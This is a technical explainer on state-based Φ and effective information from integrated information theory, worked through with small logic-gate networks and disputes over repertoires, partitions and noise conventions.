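# Measures of information integration: state-based Φ, liveliness and how they are computed

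## What is measured, and the terms needed

Measures of information integration are algorithms that assign a number to a network of interacting elements, such as neurons or logic gates. The number expresses how much information the network generates as a whole, beyond what its parts would generate separately. Information here means what the network's present state rules out about its own past, without reference to a user. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, contrast this sense with the engineer's, which usually concerns how much a user can store in a device or send through it.

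Measures of information integration grew out of a puzzle about consciousness. Consciousness depends on the thalamocortical system (the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with it) but not on the cerebellum, which has even more neurons and looks about as complicated. Consciousness fades early in the night, although thalamocortical neurons stay as active as in quiet wakefulness. It also fades in a generalised seizure, when neurons fire more strongly and in step. So neither the number of neurons nor the amount of firing explains consciousness. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, proposed that consciousness depends on a system's capacity to integrate information, and that the amount of this capacity is the amount of consciousness.

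Balduzzi and Tononi proposed state-based Φ (phi) in 2008. Earlier measures, from 1994 and 2003, gave a network a single value regardless of its state. The computation needed for state-based Φ grows factorially with the size of the network, so Gamez and Aleksander proposed liveliness as a faster substitute in *Accuracy and Performance of the State-Based Φ and Liveliness Measures of Information Integration* (2011).

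### The photodiode and the camera

Most of the motivation comes from two thought experiments. In one, a person faces a blank screen that switches on and off, and says "light" or "dark" accordingly. A photodiode, a simple light-sensitive device, sits next to the person and beeps when the screen lights up. Both respond correctly every time, but presumably only the person sees anything.

Tononi attributes the difference to the number of alternatives. The photodiode has two states, so entering one rules out one other, which is one bit of information. If the screen showed random frames from every film ever made, each frame would put the person into a different state, while the photodiode would still switch between its two. So when the person sees plain darkness, the state they enter rules out "light" and an enormous number of other things they could have seen. The person doesn't need to think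 of these alternatives, and the complexity of the scene doesn't matter, since darkness rules out as many alternatives as a busy street does.

A large number of states is not enough, though, and the camera is an example. An idealised one-megapixel sensor has a million photodiodes. With two states each, they have 2^1,000,000 joint states, or a million bits, and the sensor too would enter a different state for every film frame. Few people would call it conscious. Its photodiodes have no effect on one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if someone cut the chip into a million pieces. Its million bits are separate single bits, and none of them belongs to the camera as a whole. (A lone photodiode has no parts to separate, but it only ever has one bit.) By contrast, when surgeons sever the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, experience splits,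 and Balduzzi and Tononi take this as evidence that causal interaction between the hemispheres had held it together.

These examples rely on intuitions about what is not conscious, and a person differs from a photodiode in many ways besides the number of available states. At most, they make it plausible that a conscious system needs both a large repertoire of states and some unity. They cannot establish the stronger claim of integrated information theory, the theory behind the measures, that consciousness *is* integrated information. However, the measures do not depend on the theory being true. Balduzzi and Tononi also offer theirs as a way to describe computing systems as integrators of information, whatever its bearing on consciousness.

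### Entropy and relative entropy

To count bits when the alternatives are not equally likely, one needs entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A loaded die has less, because its outcome is easier to guess. Entropies of independent things add up, which is how a million photodiodes come to a million bits. It is also why entropy alone is no use for the purpose at hand. As Tononi points out, it gives the same figure for a million unconnected photodiodes and for a single integrated system with 2^1,000,000 states.

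The measures therefore rest on a comparison between two probability distributions, and the tool for this is relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a distribution P compared with a reference distribution Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. Before anyone looks, heads and tails each have probability 1/2, and this is the reference distribution. A poor glimpse under the rim raises the probability of heads to 3/4. The relative entropy is 3/4 × log₂ 1.5 + 1/4 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. If someone lifts the cup and sees heads, the relative entropy is 1 bit.

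| Evidence about the coin | Heads, tails | Entropy left (bits) | Relative entropy to the fair coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| A poor glimpse | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| The coin shows heads | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. When the reference is even, as it is here, relative entropy equals the reference's entropy minus the other distribution's. This is why the last two columns add up to 1 in every row.

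The shortcut fails when the reference is uneven. If the glimpse has put heads at 3/4 and lifting the cup reveals tails, entropy falls by 0.81 bits, but the relative entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, because tails had a probability of only 1/4. The direction of the comparison also matters. The relative entropy of the fair coin against the 3/4 coin is about 0.21 bits, compared with 0.19 for the reverse. Both points apply to Φ, because comparing a whole with its parts generally involves an uneven reference.

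### Elements, states and rules

Balduzzi and Tononi define their measure for a simple kind of network. Its elements are indivisible units with a fixed set of outputs, usually 0 (silent) and 1 (firing). Only an element's output can affect the rest of the network, so what happens inside it is irrelevant. Directed connections determine which elements can influence which. Each element has a rule that turns its inputs into its next output. The rule may be a logic gate, such as AND, which fires only when all its inputs fire, or it may be probabilistic.

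Time advances in steps, and an element's output depends only on its inputs one step earlier, which makes the network a first-order Markov process. A state is the set of outputs of a whole network, or of some part of it, at one step. States are written as strings, so 110 means that elements one and two are firing and element three is silent. A network of n elements, each with two possible outputs, has 2ⁿ possible states.

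Brains fit this description poorly. Balduzzi and Tononi leave elements with memory to later work, and they concede that their examples, which have a dozen elements or fewer, are too small to be realistic. Applying the measure to a brain also requires choosing what to treat as an element and how long a step should last. Tononi gives the example of stimulating one half of a brain and looking for effects in the other. After a tenth of a millisecond there are none, so Φ would be zero, but after a hundred milliseconds there are many. Tononi expected Φ in the brain to peak at steps of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. He also thought that cortical minicolumns (small groups of neurons that share inputs and outputs) might give higher values as elements than single neurons would, and whole brain areas very low ones. The value of Φ for a network can therefore change with the grain of the description,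 meaning the choice of elements and step length.

### Weightless neurons

A weightless neuron uses a lookup table, whereas most artificial neurons multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. *Iconic Training and Effective Information* (Aleksander and Gamez, 2009) describes how it works. During training, the experimenter presents a pattern of 0s and 1s at the neuron's inputs together with the desired output, and the neuron stores the pair. If a later training example pairs the same pattern with the opposite output, the neuron deletes the entry. In use, the neuron compares the incoming pattern with the stored ones and gives the output stored with the match.

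The neuron counts the positions in which the input and a stored pattern differ (the Hamming distance), and a generalisation setting fixes the largest distance that still counts as a match. When no stored pattern matches, or several match equally well, the output is random.

A neuron with two inputs and four stored entries (00, 01 and 10 give 0; 11 gives 1) is an AND gate. If the entries for 01 and 10 are removed, it becomes partly random. The input 10, for example, now differs in one position from each remaining entry. If the neuron requires an exact match, neither entry matches. If it allows one difference, both match but give opposite outputs. The neuron therefore fires at random in either case. Researchers can use such tables to calculate, for any state of a network, the probability that each neuron will fire next.

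Deleted entries can have large effects. Aleksander and Gamez trained a layer of 98 by 98 weightless neurons on portraits of Einstein, Mandela, Obama and Sarkozy, so that each portrait became a stable state of the layer. With 32 randomly chosen connections per neuron, the layer settled into one of the four portraits each time. With six connections per neuron, the Einstein and Mandela states merged into one. They attribute this to the large areas of white that the two pictures share. A neuron with few inputs is then more likely to receive the same pattern from both portraits while having to give opposite outputs, and such a neuron can no longer help to tell the portraits apart.

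### Three AND gates

A small network from Balduzzi and Tononi is enough to work through the calculations by hand. It consists of three AND gates, A, B and C. Each receives input from the other two, so A fires at the next step only if B and C are both firing now. In state 110, A and B each receive one 1 and one 0, so neither fires at the next step. C receives two 1s and fires, so the next state is 001. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

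| State now (A, B, C) | State at the next step |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 000 |
| 010 | 000 |
| 001 | 000 |
| 110 | 001 |
| 101 | 010 |
| 011 | 100 |
| 111 | 111 |

Researchers still use networks this small as test cases. The 2026 paper *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* checks its method on a network of three logic gates (OR, XOR and AND) before moving on to more realistic neurons.

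### Why researchers impose states on a network

Measuring information about the past requires knowing which past states could have produced the present one. For the three AND gates, recording the network as it runs is a poor way to find out. If fewer than two gates are firing, all three are silent from the next step on. If two are firing, one gate fires at the next step, and then all three stay silent. If all three are firing, they keep firing. A record started after the first two steps will therefore show either constant silence or constant firing, and three dead elements, or three that always fire regardless of input, would produce the same records. Since nothing in the record varies, its entropy is zero, and no statistic computed from it can reveal that the gates depend on one another.

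Passive records can also make two elements appear to affect each other when neither does. For example, the two will fire together if both copy a third.

Balduzzi and Tononi therefore intervene by setting the network to each of its possible states in turn, with equal weight, and working out what the rules produce one step later. If the rules are probabilistic, Bayes' rule converts the results into a probability for each possible cause. Tononi had used the same method in 2004 to measure the effect of one part of a network on another. He replaced the source part's outputs with independent random noise, so anything the two parts then had in common had to come from the source acting on the target. *Consilience in Causation*, a comparison of measures of causation, also justifies the random perturbations on the grounds that they go beyond statistical dependence.

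The method requires either the complete rules of the network or the ability to put the network into any state, which is easy with logic gates but impossible with a living brain. *Measuring Integrated Information* notes that the 2008 measure in practice applies only to discrete Markovian systems. Measures based on a system's spontaneous activity can use recordings, as long as the statistics of the activity stay constant over time. But they describe only what a system does when left alone, while the 2008 measure also covers what it would do from states it may never visit.

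The three gates illustrate this last difference. No row of the table leads to 110, 101 or 011, so the network can be in one of those states only if something outside put it there. Balduzzi and Tononi still count these states among the possible pasts of an isolated network, which one might fairly object to. They argue that nothing can be excluded beforehand, because a system generates information only by passing a state through its mechanisms. Excluding the three states would have a large effect even here, because 001 can only be caused by 110 and would be left with no possible cause.

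## The information generated by a single state

When a network enters a state, its rules limit what the previous state can have been. Effective information measures how strong that limit is. Balduzzi and Tononi compute it from two probability distributions over the previous state. The a priori repertoire gives every possible state the same probability, which is 1/2ⁿ for a network of n binary elements. The a posteriori repertoire gives each state the probability that it caused the current one, given the network's rules. Effective information is the relative entropy of the a posteriori repertoire with respect to the a priori repertoire:

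ei(X₀→x₁) = H[p(X₀→x₁) ‖ pmax(X₀)]

X₀ stands for the states that the experimenter imposes at time 0, and x₁ for the state the network enters at time 1. H[… ‖ …] is another notation for the relative entropy D(P‖Q). Since the a priori repertoire is even, the shortcut from the coin example applies, and effective information is a difference between two entropies:

ei(X₀→x₁) = n − H(p(X₀→x₁))

It ranges from 0 bits, when the current state excludes nothing, to n bits, when only one previous state could have caused it. (Tononi and Sporns had used the same name in 2003 for a measure of the effect of one part of a network on another.)

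### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

A network's rules run forwards. They give the probability of each next state, starting from a given previous one, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction. With a uniform a priori repertoire the factor 1/2ⁿ cancels, so the probability that state s caused x₁ is

P(s | x₁) = P(x₁ | s) / Σ P(x₁ | s′)

where the sum runs over all possible previous states s′. Epasto and Nardelli (2009), in *On a model for integrated information*, spell out the calculation for noisy elements. Each element has some probability of firing for each pattern of inputs. To get P(x₁ | s), one multiplies together, over all elements, the probability that the element gives the output it has in x₁.

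With deterministic elements, P(x₁ | s) is always 0 or 1. If k previous states lead to x₁, each has probability 1/k in the a posteriori repertoire. The entropy of this repertoire is then log₂ k, so effective information is n − log₂ k.

For the three AND gates, only 110 leads to 001, so 001 generates 3 bits. Four states (000, 100, 010 and 001) lead to 000, so 000 generates 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The state 001 generates more information because an AND gate fires only if both its inputs were 1, whereas a silent gate could have had any of the other three input patterns.

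State 111 also generates 3 bits, since its only cause is 111 itself. This holds at every step, even after the gates have been firing for a million steps. Balduzzi and Tononi also consider three elements that fire whatever their inputs. Their recorded activity would look exactly the same as that of the gates, but all eight previous states lead to 111, so effective information is zero. This is why *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) stresses that effective information depends on the mechanism and on one particular output, and is not a statistical measure.

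Elements that fire at random with 50% probability also generate 0 bits, because every previous state is equally likely to have led to the current one. Two elements that copy each other generate 2 bits in every state, the most that two binary elements can, because each state has only one possible cause. For example, state 10 can only come from 01.

Moderate noise gives intermediate values. Suppose each AND gate gives the wrong output one time in ten. For state 001, the probability of 110 as the cause falls from 1 to 0.675. The four states that normally lead to 000 get 0.075 each, and the other three get about 0.008 each. The entropy of this repertoire is 1.68 bits, so the effective information is 1.32 bits.

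| State now | Causes without noise | Bits without noise | Bits with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | one each | 3 | 1.32 |
| 111 | 111 | 3 | 2.66 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | none | undefined | 0.78 |

Noise reduces the effective information of 001 much more than that of 111. A single error can turn 000 into 001, and half of all previous states lead to 000, whereas producing 111 by accident takes at least two errors. The last row contains the states that the noiseless gates can never enter by themselves. Without noise, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero for these states, so their effective information is undefined, but any amount of noise gives them possible causes.

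### Inputs from outside the system

So far the network has been isolated. If it receives external inputs, Balduzzi and Tononi treat them as noise, because they hold that the information a system generates has to come from interactions inside it. They average over all possible external inputs, weighting them equally.

Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, describe two ways to replace input from outside the system with noise. If gates A and B are the system and C is its environment, one can make C itself random, so that A and B receive the same random signal, or put independent noise on each incoming connection, as the 2008 paper does. Barrett and Seth prefer to randomise the outside elements because the notation is simpler, and say that the choice does not affect the measure's qualitative behaviour.

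The information a state generates can differ considerably depending on whether C sends A and B the same signal or the connections have independent noise. Suppose A is firing and B is silent. For A to fire, B and the signal A received from C must both have been 1. If C sent B the same signal, B's silence means that A was previously silent, so there is one possible cause and the state generates 2 bits. With independent noise, C's signal could have reached A as 1 and B as 0, so A may have been firing. The two possible causes, A silent and A firing, then have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the state generates about 1.08 bits.

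External inputs can still contribute indirectly, once they lead one element inside the system to affect another. Balduzzi and Tononi sketch a simplified visual area in which a first row of elements takes its state entirely from outside, so that state gives no information about the system's own past. But if a second row copies the first row one step later, the second row's state specifies exactly what the first row's state was.

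### Networks that settle into faces

Listing the possible causes of a state is easy in a system with eight states. Aleksander and Gamez trained a layer of 98 by 98 weightless neurons on four portraits. This layer has 9,604 neurons and therefore 2^9604 states, so they calculated the number of causes instead of listing them. In the version with 32 random connections per neuron, if each portrait attracts a quarter of all starting states, 2^9602 states lead to each portrait. The entropy of the a posteriori repertoire is then 9,602 bits, and the portrait generates 9,604 − 9,602 = 2 bits of information.

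Two bits is very little for so many neurons, but seeing the layer settle into Obama's portrait excludes only three quarters of the possible starting states. The result was still 2 bits when Aleksander and Gamez added a second layer of the same size as a kind of retina, which raised the number of joint states to 2^19208. A quarter of the input patterns led to each portrait regardless of the first layer's initial state, so 2^19206 joint states led to each.

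In general, suppose a network has N possible states and t stable ones, and each stable state attracts an equal share, N/t, of the starting states. Then

ei = log₂ N − log₂ (N/t) = log₂ t

which Aleksander and Gamez give as the maximum for a trained stable state. In the version with six connections per neuron, half of all starting states led to the merged Einstein and Mandela state, so it generated 1 bit.

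They then replaced the random connections with local ones, so that each neuron received its inputs from a 5 by 5 square of neighbours. The layer still recovered a portrait with 70% of its pixels randomised. But from a completely random start it settled into patchworks of several faces, and no final state occurred twice in 30 runs. Neighbouring neurons share most of their inputs and tend to respond alike, so patches of one face form and grow until they meet patches of another. Larger input squares gave less fragmented pictures.

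The trained portraits generate more effective information in this network because fewer starting states lead to them. The patchworks also generate more than 2 bits, but Aleksander and Gamez could not say how much more because they had no easy way to count the stable states. They add that the extra information does not improve the network's knowledge of the world, because most of its final states are meaningless mixtures. A high value means that the final state depends closely on the starting state, which can be true of a network that is useless for recognising faces.

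Aleksander and Gamez calculated these figures differently from the 2008 measure. They count every starting state that eventually ends in the current one, whereas Balduzzi and Tononi count only the states that lead to it in a single step. Aleksander and Gamez found their count convenient for networks that settle down, and suggest that a similar approach might suit the brain, where a stimulus may take half a second to reach consciousness. In the network of three AND gates, four states lead to 000 in one step, but seven of the eight eventually end there, so 000 generates 1 bit by the 2008 definition and log₂ (8/7), or 0.19 bits, by the long-run count. For a stable state of a deterministic network, the long-run figure can never be higher, because every state that leads there in one step also ends there. Aleksander and Gamez expected a step-by-step calculation to give considerably higher values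 for their portraits.

log₂ t is the maximum for a single state only if equal shares of the starting states lead to each stable state. The gates have two stable states, 000 and 111, so log₂ t is 1 bit. But only 111 leads to 111, so that state generates 3 bits by either count. The average over starting states cannot exceed log₂ t, and for the gates it is 0.54 bits.

### The dispute over the uniform repertoire

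All the values so far depend on giving every previous state the same weight. Epasto and Nardelli generalise the formula to any a priori distribution. If each AND gate had been firing only one time in ten, independently of the others, the probability of 110 would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and state 001 would generate log₂ (1/0.009), about 6.8 bits, instead of 3. The four causes of 000 would have a combined probability of 0.972, so 000 would generate 0.04 bits instead of 1. The upper limit of n bits also holds only for the uniform repertoire.

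Balduzzi and Tononi defend the uniform distribution as a formal representation of complete ignorance about the past. Balduzzi (2011), in *Information, learning and falsification*, adds that any other distribution would bring in data that do not belong to the system. The firing rate of one in ten in the example above would be such an addition, because the rule for an AND gate does not imply it.

An alternative is to weight states by how often the network visits them. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) lists several problems with this, including that a light switch's power over a bulb would depend on how often someone flicked it, and that a system that settles into a fixed state would have no causation. In Epasto and Nardelli's general formula, a network that has settled into one fixed state likewise generates 0 bits, while one that cycles through k states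 generates log₂ k bits. Three AND gates that fire constantly would score the same as three elements unaffected by their inputs, unless the measure also considers states that do not occur.

Uniform weights can also produce absurd results. The same paper gives the example of a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. If all possible interventions count equally, the Queen of England is as much to blame as the friend, since she could have watered it too. According to the paper, uniform weights are acceptable where the model already contains only sensible possibilities, as with logic gates and neuronal connections. It also describes the compromise of considering only states that differ from the actual one in a few elements.

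A uniform distribution is a doubtful choice for neurons, at least. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, calls it inappropriate for most physical systems. In a brain it would mean that typical neurons fire about half the time, which is more extreme than an epileptic seizure and never happens in a real brain. One can reply that the a priori repertoire is a test of the mechanism, not a forecast of its behaviour. But the test then gives almost all its weight to conditions under which real neurons might not follow their usual rules.

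Barrett and Seth describe the disagreement as one between capacity and process. The uniform distribution represents what a system could do, and the observed distribution represents what it has done. They prefer the observed distribution and connect it with William James's view that consciousness is a process. Capacity and process are both reasonable to measure, and the case for uniform weights seems good when a mechanism's rules are known. It is harder to show that consciousness depends on capacity rather than process. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) notes that integrated information theory can justify the uniform distribution by taking the system's "intrinsic perspective", but only for people who accept the theory's postulates.

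*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) seeks a firmer basis for the repertoires of the theory's 2014 version by deriving them from maximum caliber, a principle that physicists already use to assign probabilities to whole paths through time. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. But maximising entropy is itself a way of assuming as little as possible, so the derivation is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the probabilities should reflect a brain's observed behaviour.

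In practice, the uniform repertoire is often unavailable. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) explains that a variable without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, has no uniform distribution. One could divide the voltages into discrete bins, but there is no standard way to choose them. For systems with memory, Barrett and Seth point out that one could randomise all past states, randomise the latest and set the earlier ones to zero, or randomise one and let a model supply the rest, with no basis for choosing among these options. Even for discrete neurons without memory, one would need the transition probabilities from every possible state, and some states may never occur during recording, as Oizumi, Amari and colleagues note in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015).

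## Comparing the whole with its parts: state-based Φ

Effective information does not distinguish an integrated network from a collection of independent parts. Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate this with four elements that form two unconnected couples, where the elements in each couple copy each other. If the first couple is in state 01 and the second is in state 10, the only possible cause is 1001, one state out of sixteen, so the system generates 4 bits. Each couple generates 2 bits by itself, so the system generates no more information than the two couples do separately.

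State-based Φ leaves out what the parts generate independently, so it is zero for the two couples. Calculating it requires a way to compare a whole with a given set of parts and a rule for choosing the parts.

### Effective information across a partition

Each part counts as a system in its own right. Its inputs from the other parts become external inputs, and noise replaces them. The part then has an a posteriori repertoire of its own, which gives the probability of each of its previous states in view of its current one. Multiplying the repertoires of all the parts gives a combined repertoire for the whole network, and this represents what the parts' states imply about the past when nothing passes between them. Effective information across the partition P is the relative entropy of the whole's a posteriori repertoire with respect to this product:

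ei(X₀→x₁/P) = H[p(X₀→x₁) ‖ p(M¹₀→μ¹₁) × … × p(Mᵐ₀→μᵐ₁)]

M¹ to Mᵐ are the parts, and μ¹₁ to μᵐ₁ are their current states. The product is usually an uneven distribution, so one can't just subtract entropies here. But if the current state has only one possible cause, and the product gives that cause probability q, the calculation reduces to log₂ (1/q).

In the example, the first couple's state implies that its previous state was 10, and the second couple's state implies 01. The combined repertoire therefore gives 1001 a probability of 1, and effective information across this partition is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

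A badly chosen partition gives a very different answer. Suppose each part contains one element from each couple. Every element now copies something outside its own part, so a part's current state gives no information about its previous one, and each of the four possible previous states has probability 1/4. Multiplying the parts' probabilities gives 1001 a probability of 1/16, and effective information across the partition is 4 bits. Because this partition splits both couples, it doesn't reveal that the couples are independent of each other. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore search for the system's "weakest link", the partition into the parts that depend on each other least.

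### Choosing the partition

Choosing the partition with the lowest effective information favours lopsided partitions. A single binary element can share at most 1 bit with the rest of a network of any size, so cutting off one element usually gives a low value. Barrett and Seth point out that, without a correction, most systems would have a minimum partition of one element against the remainder, and a trivially small Φ. Partitions into many parts have the opposite problem, since they cut more connections and tend to give high values.

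Balduzzi and Tononi correct for both by dividing effective information by

N_P = (m − 1) × min Hmax(Mᵏ₀)

where m is the number of parts and Hmax is the maximum entropy of a part, which for binary elements is just the number of elements in it. For a network of 100 binary elements, the divisor is 1 if one element faces the other 99, 50 if the network splits in half, and 99 if every element is a part by itself.

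They also allow a "partition" with only one part, which leaves the network undivided. The formula above would always give zero for it, because it would compare the whole with itself, and the undivided network would always be selected. They therefore define its value as the effective information of the whole system, with a divisor equal to the system's maximum entropy (n for n binary elements). This definition has some basis in the original formula. If no element has a connection to itself, an element taken alone carries no information about its own past, so splitting the network into single elements gives the same number of bits as leaving it undivided. The undivided network still has the lower normalised value in this case, unless both are zero, because its divisor is n and the divisor for the single elements is n − 1.

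The minimum information partition (MIP) is the one with the lowest normalised value. If several tie, the one with the lowest effective information before normalisation wins. Φ is then the effective information across the MIP, without the divisor:

Φ(x₁) = ei(X₀→x₁/MIP)

The normalisation therefore helps to select the partition but plays no further part in the result.

These rules set an upper limit on Φ. The normalised value at the MIP is at most ei/n, the value for the undivided network, and no partition has a divisor larger than n. Φ is the product of the normalised value and the divisor, so it never exceeds ei, the effective information of the whole state, which is itself at most n bits.

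### The three AND gates

The network of three AND gates has five partitions: three cut off a single gate, one separates all three gates, and one leaves the network undivided. State 001, for example, has only one possible cause, 110. Each cut connection carries independent noise instead of its signal, with 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose the cut separates B from A and C. In the part with A and C, C is firing and A is silent. C fires only if A was firing and the noise in place of B's signal was 1, so A must have been firing. If C had been silent, A would now be silent for certain. If C had been firing, A would be silent half the time, depending on the noise. So C was silent with probability 2/3 and firing with probability 1/3. B receives only noise, so it was silent or firing with probability 1/2 each. The combined repertoire gives 110 a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and effective information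 across the partition is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Cutting off A gives the same value by symmetry.

Cutting off C loses more information. A and B are both silent, which has probability 1 if both were silent before, 1/2 if one of them was firing, and 1/4 if both were. By Bayes' rule, their previous state was 00 with probability 4/9, 10 or 01 with probability 2/9 each, and 11 with probability 1/9. The probability of 110 is therefore 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18, which gives 4.17 bits.

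| Parts, state 001 | Effective information (bits) | Divisor | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C; B | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| B and C; A | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| A and B; C | 4.17 | 1 | 4.17 |
| A; B; C | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Undivided | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The undivided network has the lowest normalised value, so Φ is 3 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi report the same figure for these three gates.

For state 000, the whole's repertoire assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the four possible causes. Cutting off any one gate gives 0.67 bits, which normalisation leaves unchanged because the divisor is 1. Splitting the network into three single gates gives 1 bit, or 0.5 after normalisation. The undivided network also gives 1 bit, or 0.33 after normalisation. It has the lowest normalised value, so it is again the MIP, and Φ is 1 bit.

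State 111 requires the tie-break. If A and B are both firing, each must have received a 1 from the other, so both were firing before, regardless of noise from C. The combined repertoire is missing only C's own past, a loss of 1 bit, with a divisor of 1. The undivided network generates 3 bits, with a divisor of 3. Both normalised values are 1, and the tie-break selects the lower number of bits, so Φ is 1 bit.

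The states 001 and 111 both have 3 bits of effective information but very different values of Φ. When all three gates fire, the current states of any two determine the previous states of those two, and the whole adds only the state of the third. When only one gate fires, no pair determines as much about its own past.

### How much depends on the noise

The assumption of independent noise on every cut connection needs some support, because it changes the result. Balduzzi and Tononi's *Qualia* (2009) states the convention directly: connections outside the mechanism under study count as external noise, and the calculation averages over them independently. Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, gives it as a formula. The probability that a part enters its current state y from a previous state x is the product of the probabilities for its individual elements,

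Pr*(y | x) = Π Pr(yⱼ | x)

so that nothing outside the part can make its elements vary together.

With shared noise, an outside element sends the same random signal to all its targets. In state 001, with B cut off, we can then infer from C's firing that B's signal was 1. A received the same 1 and stayed silent, so C must have been silent at the previous time step. The part containing A and C therefore specifies its own past completely, and only B's past state is unspecified. Effective information across this partition falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit, which gives it a normalised value of 1, the same as the undivided network. The tie-break picks the smaller unnormalised value, so Φ drops from 3 bits to 1.

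Searching only bipartitions also changes the result. Balduzzi and Tononi do this for most of their examples, to save computation.

| Noise and search | Φ of 001 | Φ of 000 | Φ of 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, all partitions and the undivided network | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent noise, bipartitions only | 1.58 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Shared noise, all partitions and the undivided network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
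| Shared noise, bipartitions only | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |

The table shows that shared noise can't produce 3 bits with either search, so the published figure probably used independent noise. It also casts some doubt on Barrett and Seth's view that the choice doesn't change the measure's qualitative behaviour, because with shared noise and the full search, Φ no longer distinguishes a network with one gate firing from a silent one. Their view may well hold for the larger networks they had in mind, but anyone who compares published values of Φ needs to know which noise and which search produced them.

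Neither convention is obviously right. Independent noise doesn't reflect the fact that a real neuron sends the same spikes down all its branches. Shared noise lets an outside element coordinate the elements of a part, and the cut should arguably remove such coordination. According to Griffith, Tononi's later papers, from 2008 and 2012, dropped both the noise on individual connections and the undivided network.

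### When the parts point to the wrong past

In the table for state 001, cutting off C gives 4.17 bits of effective information, more than the 3 bits the whole network generates. Effective information across a partition therefore does not seem to be the share of the whole's information that the parts leave out.

This happens because the parts can be misleading. Since A and B are silent, their repertoire makes it likely that they were silent before and gives a probability of only 1/9 that both were firing, which is what happened. Without knowing their current state, the probability would be 1/4, so the part's state makes the true past look less likely. Relative entropy counts the information needed to correct this error as well as the information that is missing.

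Griffith objects to this feature with an even smaller example. One element fires if either it or its neighbour was firing, and the neighbour copies it. State 10 has one possible cause, 01, and generates 2 bits. Judging from the first element's firing alone, the probability that it was firing before is 2/3, but it was silent. Effective information across the only bipartition is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, which is more than the entropy of the entire system. Griffith takes this as Φ because he leaves out the undivided network. Under the original rules, the undivided network has a normalised value of 1, against 2.58 for the bipartition, so Φ is 2 bits. Griffith's objection therefore applies to the later version of the measure. For the 2008 version, the example shows that effective information across a single partition is not a share of the whole's information, although Φ itself never exceeds that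 information.

The example also shows that a search over bipartitions can overestimate Φ for a particular state, since it gives 2.58 bits here instead of 2. Balduzzi and Tononi say that such a search gives a lower bound, but they are referring to the expected value.

Epasto and Nardelli use a simpler comparison, subtracting the sum of the parts' effective information from the effective information of the whole. This is close to the informal description of Φ, but for a single state it is not the same quantity. With independent noise on each cut connection, subtraction gives 2.84 bits instead of 4.17 for the partition that cuts C off from A and B, and 1.92 instead of 1.58 for the one that cuts off B. Subtraction depends on how far each part narrows down its past, but not on whether the remaining states are the right ones.

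Subtraction can give a negative number. Suppose that a network's two elements both copy the first element's previous state, each with a 10% chance of error, and that the first is now firing while the second is silent. Their states give equally strong but opposite evidence about the first element's past, so the whole generates 0 bits. Taken alone, the first element was firing before with 90% probability, so it generates 0.53 bits, while the second generates none. The difference is −0.53 bits. Relative entropy gives 0.74 bits across the same partition, and Φ by the 2008 rules is 0, because the undivided network generates no information.

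### Disconnected networks

Any measure of integration should be zero when a network consists of separate pieces. Balduzzi and Tononi state that Φ is, and Epasto and Nardelli prove it for their own formula. They consider a network V with two parts, A′ and A″, that do not influence each other, and assume that every previous state is equally likely.

The previous states of the two parts are then independent, even once the current state is known, so the entropy of V's a posteriori repertoire is the sum of the entropies for A′ and A″. With a uniform a priori repertoire, effective information is the number of elements minus this entropy. Writing |V| for the number of elements in V, and H with a subscript for the entropy of each a posteriori repertoire, the difference between the whole and the parts is

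(|V| − H_V) − (|A′| − H_A′) − (|A″| − H_A″) = 0

because |V| = |A′| + |A″| and H_V = H_A′ + H_A″.

The relative entropy formula gives a Φ of zero when the parts are independent. The whole's a posteriori repertoire then equals the product of the parts' a posteriori repertoires, so the relative entropy is zero, and no other partition can have a lower value.

Epasto and Nardelli's argument omits that last step. They prove that the difference is zero for the partition between the two disconnected pieces, but they define Φ by the partition with the lowest normalised value, and with subtraction another partition may have a value below zero. If we add an isolated third element to the two noisy copiers above, separating the first copier from the other two elements still gives −0.53 bits. Taking the minimum would therefore select this partition instead of the one between the disconnected pieces.

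Epasto and Nardelli's generalisation to other starting distributions covers Φ as well as effective information, and it allows any time step. The divisor then uses the parts' actual entropies instead of their maximum ones. But the proof depends on the uniform distribution, and the result can fail without it. Suppose two unconnected elements each keep their own state and start as 00 or 11 with equal probability. If they are now in 11, the whole generates 1 bit, since that state rules out one of the two possible starting states. Each element alone also generates 1 bit, so the difference is −1. The calculation counts the same bit twice because the elements' pasts are correlated. The theorem also holds for uneven distributions if the two parts start out independent of each other.

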